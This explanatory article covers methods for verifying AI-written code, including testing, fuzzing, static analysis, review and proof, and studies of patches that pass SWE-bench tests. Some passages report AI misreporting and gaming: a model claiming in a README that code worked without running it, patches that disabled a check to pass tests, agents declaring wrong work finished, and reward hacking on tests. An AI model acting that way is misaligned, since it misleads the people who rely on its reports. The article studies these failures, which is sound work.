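# Verifying AI-written code with tests, fuzzing, review and formal methods

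## What does it mean to verify a program, and what are the methods?

Software verification means checking whether a program does what people meant it to do. The oldest way is to run the code and look at the results. Programmers have since added automatic tests, tools that examine code without running it, review by colleagues, and mathematical proof. These methods vary a lot in the time and effort they take, and even more in what we can conclude when they find no problems. AI systems can now produce far more code than anyone has time to read, so it is important to know what each method can and cannot establish.

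### Bugs, specifications and oracles

A bug is a place where a program does something other than what people meant it to do. Finding one requires a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do, because the code shows only what it does. A specification can be a sentence in ordinary language ("return the position of this number in the list") or a formula in formal logic.

*Properties for the People* (Pierce, 2026) illustrates correctness with a picture of sets. The largest set contains every conceivable behaviour, such as every possible pairing of an input with an output. Within it, the specification defines the set of allowed behaviours, and the program produces a set of actual behaviours. The program is correct if all its actual behaviours are allowed, and any that are not allowed are bugs.

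In practice, the boundary of the allowed region is unclear. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay about AI code generation, points out that a request in plain English leaves most of the requester's intent unstated, so the language model has to guess the rest. An AI-written program can therefore match its prompt word for word and not be what the user wanted. The essay notes that incomplete specifications are not new, since programmers have always built on other people's libraries with little more than a thin README file and some unwritten assumptions.

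An oracle is whatever decides whether a particular output is right. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts (the input, the program, the output and the oracle) and illustrate them with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, it is right, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but somebody or something has to supply that rule. This is easy for leap years, but nobody has the right answer to hand for a program that forecasts river levels. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

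An oracle can be based on a written specification, a second program that does the same job, an earlier version of the program, a person's judgement or, more recently, what a language model learned in training. It can also be based on the current code, in which case the test records what the program returns today and fails if that changes. Mughal and Bilal note that such an oracle catches later changes but not existing bugs. If the leap-year function were wrong about 1900, the test would treat the wrong answer as correct.

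People can also disagree about what counts as correct behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that each system has one true oracle, since one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's or from a user's. For practical purposes, the paper lets the author of the pull request (a proposed change to existing code) decide, and that author may be a machine. This is convenient as a definition, but in practice it makes an AI system the judge of its own work when it wrote the change.

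### A running example: binary search

Binary search looks up a number in a sorted list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating on the remainder. In Java it takes about ten lines:

```java
// Position of target in the sorted array a, or -1 if absent
static int search(int[] a, int target) {
    int low = 0;
    int high = a.length - 1;
    while (low <= high) {
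        int mid = (low + high) / 2;    // the faulty line
        if (a[mid] == target) return mid;
        if (a[mid] < target) low = mid + 1;
        else high = mid - 1;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The variables `low` and `high` mark the ends of the range still being searched, and `mid` is their midpoint. This works on any array a programmer would normally think to try. But a Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647 (2^31 − 1).

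A binary search for a value near the end of an array of 1.5 billion elements first checks the midpoint, 749,999,999. The value lies to the right, so `low` becomes 750,000,000 while `high` stays at 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer, so it wraps round to −2,044,967,297. Halving that gives a midpoint of −1,022,483,648. Arrays have no negative positions, so the program stops with an error on the second step of the search.

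*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) gives the history of this line. Joshua Bloch, an engineer at Google, had written the binary search in Java's standard library. The bug stayed there for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program and was reported to Sun, the company behind Java. Bloch then found the same error in Jon Bentley's well-known book *Programming Pearls*, where it had gone unnoticed for two decades. Bentley had tested the program and proved it correct. The book describes the line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down. This is true for mathematical integers, but not for 32-bit integers when the sum exceeds their maximum value. According to Bloch, arrays large enough to cause this error were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

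Bloch says the bug can appear at 2^30 elements, or about a billion, though it actually takes one more. With exactly 2^30 elements, the two ends add up to at most 2^31 − 2, which just fits. One fix is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never forms the large sum. For C, Bloch proposed a different fix, but it could still overflow when adding two signed numbers, and the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the post in February 2008.

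*A survey of binary search* records that programmers have since argued over whether the fault lies in binary search or in the integer type. The answer hardly matters for verification. People who called the library function wanted the position of a number and got an error, so the program had a bug either way.

### The six methods

A single failing case is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none takes an argument. A quiz in Communications of the ACM about faulty binary searches relies on this difference.

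A unit test runs one piece of a program on an input the programmer chose and compares the result with an expected value. A very simple example, from the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* (Khachaturov, 2026), is checking that `add(2, 2)` equals 4. Programmers collect such tests into a test suite, which reports pass or fail. A failure means the program has a bug, unless the expected value was wrong. A pass covers only the inputs in the suite, so a binary search that passes on a hundred short arrays can still overflow on a very long one.

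Property-based testing checks a general rule instead of chosen examples. Khachaturov's rule is that `add(x, y)` equals `add(y, x)` for all integers; Pierce's is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The programmer writes the rule as a function that returns true or false, and a tool such as the Python library Hypothesis generates inputs and reports any that break it. Pierce gives a faulty `reverse` for which the testing tool reports the list [1, 2]. The generated inputs may include cases that nobody thought of. Anthropic, the AI company, notes that a developer who does not think to test an edge case has probably not handled it in the code either. A counterexample shows that a bug is present, but failing to find one proves little, because the inputs may miss the bug or the rule may be too weak to detect it. For example, a `reverse` that returned every list unchanged would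 satisfy Pierce's rule.

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, usually variations on some samples. Most fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach somewhere new. Khachaturov calls fuzzing the "industrial-strength cousin" of property-based testing. In practice the two differ in their oracles, because a fuzzer usually has no description of the right output and only registers crashes and hangs. It often runs with a sanitizer, extra instrumentation that reports memory errors as they happen. When a fuzzer finds a failure, it gives the programmer an input to replay, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. A week of fuzzing without a crash does not show that the program is free of bugs.

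Static analysis examines code without running it and reports warnings about specific places in the code. One common technique tracks the range of values that a variable can have. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, works through a program that takes a number x between −10 and 10, doubles it if it is above 5, replaces it with 9 − x otherwise, and then divides 20 by the result. Doubling gives something from 12 to 20, and the other branch gives something from 4 to 19. Neither range includes zero, so the analyser can establish that the division is safe for every permitted input without trying any of them. Static analysis can therefore show that a program has no bugs of a particular kind, provided that the tool is sound, meaning that it never overlooks a case. Many everyday tools give up that guarantee to produce fewer warnings.

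In human review, a colleague reads a patch (a proposed change to existing code) and its description, comments on the patch, and either approves it or sends it back. The oracle is the reviewer's understanding of what the change should do. Review can catch the widest range of problems of the six methods, because a person can notice that the code solves the wrong problem, which no tool can do without a statement of the right one. It also gives the weakest guarantee, because an approval means only that one person saw nothing wrong, and a comment is an opinion until somebody confirms it.

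Formal verification produces a proof that a program meets a formal specification, and a small, separate program then checks the proof. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language with proof built in, calls it the only approach that can ensure that a program works in all possible cases. This is about right for a program's full behaviour, though Vojdani's range analysis also covers all cases for one narrow question. A program may still be correct when a proof attempt fails, because the prover may just have been unable to find the argument. A successful proof covers only what the specification describes, so, as Kleppmann (2025) expects in *Prediction*, writing the specification will become the hard part as AI takes over the proving.

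Khachaturov ranks these mechanisms by cost and reliability. Review is cheap and its reliability "variable". Tests and fuzzing cost more and are highly reliable, but only for the paths they exercise. Proof is very expensive and its reliability "absolute". Khachaturov qualifies this later in the same lecture, saying that a proof shows that the code matches the specification, but the specification may be wrong. Bentley's binary search had this problem because its proof was about integers with no upper limit.

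An AI system can help with any of the six methods, but its own assurance that its code works is not a method of verification. Vojdani reports an exchange with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, which had written in the project's README that the program worked. A simple demonstration then gave wrong results, and the model acknowledged that it had written the claim without running that demonstration.

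### Rules for every program and rules for one

Some rules apply to almost all software. A program should not read memory that does not belong to it, divide by zero or run past the end of an array. Other rules are specific to one program, such as the rule that each voter in an election system votes once. Nothing in the programming language or the computer implies that rule, so a system that counted some ballots twice would run without crashing and print the wrong total.

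*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, divides oracles in a similar way. An implicit oracle detects "obvious" faults such as crashes and needs no knowledge of what the program is for. A specified oracle checks the program's behaviour against a formal specification. The paper adds that most testers in industry have neither a formal specification nor an automatic oracle, so they have to check the program's behaviour by hand.

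Fuzzers and static analysers can have the universal rules built in once and then check new programs with little effort. They won't detect the double-counted ballots unless somebody writes down the rule about voters. Unit tests, properties and formal proofs can all express that rule, but someone has to think of it and state it correctly, whereas a reviewer may already know it.

Whether a tool detects the binary search bug can depend on incidental details. In Java, the negative midpoint causes an immediate error, which breaks a universal rule, so any tool that tried a large enough array would report it. In C, as Bloch explains, the same line reads from an arbitrary place in memory, with unpredictable results. If a programmer had added a check that returned −1 ("not found") whenever the midpoint was negative, the crash would disappear, but the function would report that a number was missing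 when it was there. A tool could detect that error only with an oracle that specifies what a search should return.

### Misses, false alarms and detection rates

A verification method can fail to report a real bug (a miss) or report a bug that does not exist (a false alarm).

Barr and colleagues formalize this by comparing a real oracle D with an imagined perfect oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that it has no misses, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so that it raises no false alarms. In general, no test oracle can be both. G doesn't exist for any but the most trivial programs, so researchers have to estimate both kinds of error indirectly. In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues expose false alarms by generating extra test cases, and misses by mutation testing, which involves making many small changes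 to the program and checking which ones the oracle fails to detect.

An analyser can raise a false alarm because it tracks too little information about a program. Suppose a program copies x into y and then divides by x − y + 1, which is always 1. An analyser that tracks only ranges, and has x and y each between 4 and 20, calculates that the divisor lies between −15 and 17. Because that range includes zero, it issues a warning. Language models can also raise false alarms by misdiagnosing an error. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a developer who asked Claude for help after their plagiarism-detection tool stopped with an error. Claude wrongly blamed a complicated recursive function and submitted a fix for a bug that did not exist. Each false alarm takes someone's time, and people who receive too many stop reading the reports.

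The detection rate is the share of a known set of bugs that a method reports. It depends as much on the set as on the method. For example, a fuzzer that finds 90% of bugs that cause crashes and none that cause wrong answers would find 72 bugs in a set of 80 crashes and 20 wrong answers, but only 18 in a set of 20 crashes and 80 wrong answers. A detection rate should also come with a false-alarm count, since a tool that flagged every line of code would have a detection rate of 100%.

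The source of the bugs also matters. Researchers often use seeded bugs, which they put into a program on purpose. They then know exactly how many there are, but these bugs may be simpler than the ones programmers make by accident, or just different. Collections of real bugs avoid that problem but contain only the bugs that somebody eventually found. A list of the known bugs in Java's library compiled in 2004 would have left out the overflow in binary search. An evaluation based on that list would not have penalized a method for missing the overflow, and might well have counted a report of it as a false alarm.

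### How much code AI writes

The share of code written by AI depends on what one counts. On GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as a draft by an AI agent, a system that carries out a programming task from a short instruction. The share was 17% in March (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). GitHub counts pull requests, not lines of code, and treats the figure as a minimum because it includes only the agents it can detect. Google put AI's share of its own new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured.

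Agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub are also more likely to change more than one file: about 87% do, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent. Rojas notes that this can give reviewers more to check in each one.

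## How much does a passing test suite prove?

Two unit tests for the binary search might look like this in Java:

```java
int[] a = {1, 3, 5};

@Test void findsPresentValue()   { assertEquals(1, search(a, 3)); }
@Test void reportsMissingValue() { assertEquals(-1, search(a, 4)); }
```

The function `assertEquals` checks that its two arguments are equal. The first test passes if the search finds 3 at position 1 (Java counts positions from 0), and the second passes if the search returns −1 for the missing 4. Both tests pass, which proves only what the program returned for two searches in one short list.

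Even a function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. The programmer therefore has to infer that the code works on untested inputs from its results on the tested ones. This inference is often reasonable, but it is wrong for the binary search, which overflows on very long arrays.

Researchers who study automatic bug fixing have separate words for passing the tests and being right. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch "plausible" if it passes a particular test suite. They use "correct" for the broader claim that the patched program does everything it is supposed to do.

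### Random tests and the 3/n bound

If the tests are random, statistics can put a number on the inference. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from that same population. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

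Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand random tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the program fails on at most about 0.3% of inputs. A service that handles a million requests a day could still get 3,000 of them wrong. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. The "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the program has a 95% chance of meeting the bound.

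The bound also covers only inputs that come from the same source as the tests. A million successful random searches in arrays of up to 1,000 elements would give a bound of three failures per million for searches in arrays like those. But in an array of 1.5 billion elements, the same program fails on every search for a value in the upper half.

Most unit tests aren't random, so the formula doesn't apply to them, and there is no other formula for how much a clean run of hand-picked tests rules out. Still, a programmer who tries an empty list, a list with one element and a value beyond the end is looking where bugs tend to be, and ten such tests may find more bugs than a thousand random ones.

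### The chance that passing code is wrong

A developer whose tests have just passed probably cares less about failure rates than about whether this particular piece of code is wrong anyway. The answer depends on the tests, but also on how often the code's author makes mistakes in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let w be the share of programs that are wrong before testing, m the share of wrong programs that pass (the suite's miss rate), and c the share of correct programs that pass. The chance that a passing program is wrong is then

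w × m / (w × m + (1 − w) × c)

The top line counts the wrong programs that pass, and the bottom line counts everything that passes. Here is the result for 1,000 programs and a suite that misses a quarter of the wrong ones and passes all the correct ones:

| Wrong before testing | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that pass | Chance that a passing program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 900 | 2.7% |
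| 400 | 100 | 600 | 14.3% |
| 800 | 200 | 200 | 50% |

The test suite is equally good in every row, but code that passes it has a small chance of containing a bug in the first row and a 50% chance in the last.

The formula requires a value for m, which nobody knows on an ordinary project. Programmers use coverage and mutation score instead, because they can compute both.

### Coverage and mutation testing

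Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. The search for 4 in [1, 3, 5] runs every line of the binary search, including the faulty one, so this test alone gives 100% line coverage. It never executes `return mid`, but that statement is on the same line as its `if`. Branch coverage is stricter because it requires tests to make every condition both true and false. The search for 3 makes that `if` condition true, which was the only outcome missing. Together, the two tests give full line and branch coverage without exposing the overflow.

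Low coverage is informative because a test can't find a bug in a line it never runs. High coverage is much less informative because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a test can run a line without checking what the line did. If someone deleted both calls to `assertEquals` and kept the searches, coverage would stay at 100%.

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects small changes to the program. A tool makes many such changes, one at a time, and runs the suite on each altered copy, called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Suppose the tool changes `while (low <= high)` to `while (low < high)`. Both tests still pass, because the search finds 3 on its first step and still correctly reports that 4 is missing. But the mutant can no longer find 5, because its loop stops when one candidate is left. The programmer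 can catch this mutant by adding `assertEquals(2, search(a, 5))`, a useful test that the coverage report didn't suggest because coverage was already full.

However, some mutants aren't bugs. If the tool makes the midpoint round up instead of down, the search works just as well, so no valid test can kill the mutant. Like any oracle based on the current code, a mutation score is also a poor guide to bugs that are already there.

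Researchers have long disagreed about how well coverage predicts the bugs that a test suite will find. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured effectiveness by the number of mutants killed. According to their conclusions, quoted in a 2021 post on the blog It Will Never Work in Theory, suites with more tests or higher coverage did better, but the correlation with coverage was only low to moderate once suite size was held constant. Much of the apparent benefit of coverage therefore came from having more tests. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) objected that programmers seldom compare several suites for one program and usually want to know whether the one they have is any good. Of the coverage measures it compared across a large set of open-source projects, statement coverage best predicted the number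 of mutants killed.

Both papers used mutants instead of real bugs. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known real bugs. In the condition where the models saw the corrected code, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was below 0.5 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and typically below 0.2 among suites from the same model. Coverage and mutation score were more useful for comparing one model's tests with another's, though that comparison has only 13 data points.

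In the other condition, the models saw the buggy code and had to write tests that exposed the bug, much as anyone checking a new program does. Coverage no longer reliably indicated whether a suite would catch the bug. Mutation testing doesn't work in this condition because it needs a suite that passes on the current code, and any test that reveals the bug fails on that code.

Another problem with coverage is that it soon reaches its ceiling. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100% for most suites while the mutation score varied, and the correlation between them was 0.11. Suites with more tests tended to have slightly lower mutation scores. A team that requires 90% coverage will find its untested code but won't learn much about its miss rate.

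### Testing passing patches again

A more direct way to estimate the miss rate is to test passing code more thoroughly. Most studies of this kind use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from Python projects. An AI agent receives the issue and the project's code and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The grader then runs tests that came with the human fix. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once it is patched, and the rest should pass on both versions.

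*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, March 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had GPT-4o mini write tests meant to pass with either the human's patch or the agent's and fail with the other. These tests showed that 260 of the agents' patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human fixes.

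A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't tell for the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behaviour in question. One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch disabled the check in that mode instead of repairing it, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

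Wang and colleagues estimated from this sample that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. They counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. Counting all of them as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%. Wu and colleagues add that any such estimate depends on the 77 patches being typical of the rest.

A few months later, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests and reviewed the cases in which the human fix and an agent's patch gave different results. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test covered only data with gaps in both x and y, so a patch that raised an error when only x had a gap still passed. The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with similarly weak tests. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. Separately, they found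 79 patches that had been counted as passing only because the program that reads the test log had misread it.

### SWE-ABS

The same first author then led a much larger study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026). The team collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages, and ran the patches again.

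The first stage deals with code that the existing tests never run. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the human fix and the original tests. It then loosens any test that depends on an incidental detail of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program analysis finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes further tests for any of those lines that the tests still don't run.

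The second stage is a form of mutation testing in which a language model makes the changes instead of mechanical edits. GPT-5 alters the human fix so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each altered version behaves differently from the human fix. If a wrong version goes undetected, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a harmless version fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test that rejected it. The researchers labelled 100 of the altered versions themselves, and the vote agreed with their labels on 98%.

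The first batch of generated tests, before either refinement, caught at least one previously passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Targeting lines the tests hadn't run raised this to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. So most of the extra errors were in code that the tests already ran but didn't check closely enough.

One task shows how small such an oversight can be. The task was to change how the web framework Django starts the command-line client of the PostgreSQL database. The new code had to pass the user's password in an environment variable, which Python requires to be text, so the human-written fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only one password, "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, but they fail when the password is a number. The paper's summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords,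 so someone could argue that these patches met the request, though they probably wouldn't satisfy a user with a numeric password.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. The agent TRAE, using the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and most of the rest to mishandled data types and edge cases.

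These results also give a value for m in Bayes' rule. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, and the stronger tests were right to reject another 2,184 that had passed, then 6,143 attempts (41%) were wrong. The original tests missed 36% of them, so m is about 0.36.

However, a suite's miss rate also depends on which model wrote the code. SWE-ABS also reports results for single models that all used the same simple command-line setup. Under the stronger tests, GPT-4o's score fell from 23.2% to 16.8%, which means that it got 416 of the 500 tasks wrong and 32 of those had passed the original tests, a miss rate of 8%. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.4% to 58%, with 210 tasks wrong, of which 82 had passed, a miss rate of 39%. Claude made half as many errors, but the original tests missed a far larger share of them,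 presumably because its wrong patches were closer to being right. As a result, a pass from Claude was only slightly more trustworthy, as the stronger tests rejected 22% of its passing patches and 28% of GPT-4o's.

Models have improved much since then, so none of these percentages describes a current model. But *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (October 2026), which studied four models including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, still found defective patches that passed the tests.

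### Do the stronger tests reject correct patches?

The SWE-ABS team inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where a test required something specific to the human fix. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The human fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test then required at most 42 characters, although the issue mentioned no such limit. A patch that fixed the crash but showed more text would have failed.

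The team corrected or removed those tests before computing the 19.78%. Leaving out all 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches, a reasonable cautious figure. The paper also describes 53 out of 500 as a 10.6% rate of wrongly rejecting correct work. Wu and colleagues object that this is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the second share. It can't be worked out from the hand classification of 100 rejected patches, which sorted them by type of error and had no category for correct patches.

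All three studies use the human fix as their oracle, but where the issue leaves something open, that fix is just one person's choice. The "solved issues" study left 51 patches undecided because it did not treat that choice as the specification. SWE-ABS gives a verdict on every patch, so part of the difference between its 20% and the earlier 11% may come from patches that the "solved issues" study would have left undecided.

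### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers can judge things that its tests don't cover. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

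The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. That rate partly reflects the reviewers and the conditions of the study, since the issues were old and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR used it as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rates. Without it, the gap was 35 points. In METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

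Maintainers rejected some passing patches for reasons other than bugs. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught only the first two kinds of problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work. With Claude 4 Opus, a good number of patches moved from failing the tests to having only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than the Anthropic models'.

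So the 24 points are a poor estimate of how much faulty code the tests let through, and a better one of how much work is left after the tests pass. Even for the work left, METR cautions that the agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that works. METR's maintainers reviewed a small set of failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports much more widespread problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks from the benchmark, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks.

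In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so if a working solution uses a different name, the tests crash before checking anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't in the description. For instance, the description of a SymPy task covers only one of the three problems that the original fix solved, but the tests check all three.

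The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. Tasks with impossible tests are more likely to be in that group. Still, about 82 tasks were faulty, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have a serious problem. The engineers who originally selected the tasks were supposed to remove such cases.

Passing a test that requires something nobody could infer from the task description is evidence that the model saw the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from Django's release history.

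OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Weak tests are harder to notice because people don't complain when their code passes. The engineers most often named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

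*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an attempt to clean up the benchmark, describes a task in which the instructions and the tests conflict. Two agents followed the instructions and reported a program's name as "Sample.app". The test requires "Sample", because the human fix removes ".app", a step the instructions don't mention.

Tests that reject correct code also make a pass less reliable, because fewer correct programs pass while just as many wrong ones do. In the SWE-ABS figures, 41% of attempts are wrong and the tests miss 36% of those, so about 20% of passing patches are wrong. If the tests also rejected a fifth of the correct patches, this would rise to about 24%.

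*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. It counts a test as too strict only if the test rejects an actual alternative fix, and as too weak only if a counterexample exposes an actual patch as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the alternative fixes and ran them. Running a fix shows whether the test rejects it, but whether the fix was a reasonable reading of the task is still a matter of opinion, and in this audit the models made that judgment.

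## What changes when an AI writes the tests or is trained to pass them?

Coding agents usually write tests for their own code and report a task as done once the tests pass. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than passing somebody else's, because the model may have made the same mistake in the tests as in the code. When developers train a model by rewarding it for passing tests, it may also learn to pass them without doing the task, even if the tests are good.

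Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how far agents can rely on their own checks. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one, and hidden tests graded every step. Agents completed about 95% of requests when they worked from the developers' own code. When they built on their own unchecked work, only 51% of chains ended with all the hidden tests passing. The agents had declared wrong work finished and carried on, and their own tests barely lowered the chance of missing an error. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests and no person reviewed them, so unclear requests may explain some of the failures.

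### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose a shop wants orders of $50 or more to ship free, and a model misreads this as "more than $50". It might write this Python function and test:

```python
def ships_free(total):
    return total > 50              # should be >=

def test_ships_free():
    assert ships_free(60) == True
    assert ships_free(50) == False # should be True
```

Both assertions pass, but the second passes only because it repeats the same misreading. That assertion is worse than no test for $50, because anyone who later corrects the function will see a test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

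A separate tester could also misread the rule, but would have to make the same mistake independently. Suppose one reader in ten gets this rule wrong. If the tester reads the request separately, the code and the test are both wrong in about 1% of cases. That rises to 10% if the test is based on the programmer's reading, and the test's miss rate for this bug, the m in Bayes' rule, rises from 10% to 100%.

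*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure: two things based on the same interpretation fail on the same inputs. It adds that a builder that gets the code right may still test only the behaviour it had in mind. A later change can then break other behaviour without any test failing.

### Expected values copied from buggy code

A model can also copy a bug into its tests if it works out the expected values from the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. The method `StringUtils.equals` should return true if two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types. A buggy version returned false when comparing "abc" stored as a `String` with "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`. A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that the two are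 not equal.

The researchers measured how often this happens using the same 318 Java methods and 11 models as in their coverage study. Each method has a buggy version and a fixed one, and they ran every generated test on both. A test that passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one checks for the buggy behavior, while a test with the opposite results catches the bug.

| Code the model saw | Tests that endorse the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
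|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Fixed version | 0.5% | 8.5% |

Most of the other tests passed on both versions or failed on both. When the models were given the buggy code, their tests were slightly more likely to assert the buggy behavior than to catch it. On average, a model caught the bug in 45 of the 318 methods (14%).

Models that wrote more tests that caught bugs when given fixed code also wrote more tests that accepted bugs as correct when given buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. Perhaps models that understand code well also reproduce its faults more accurately. The models tested were from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, but the correlation is a reason not to assume that more capable models will avoid the problem.

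Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that some test generators keep only the tests that pass on the current code. This makes the problem worse because it discards every test that has found an existing bug.

### When a failing test is wrong

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, another 16.4% of the tests written from buggy code failed on both the buggy and the fixed versions. The researchers attribute these failures to the model inventing behaviour that neither version has. Including the tests that matched the bug, about a fifth of all the tests contradicted the fixed code.

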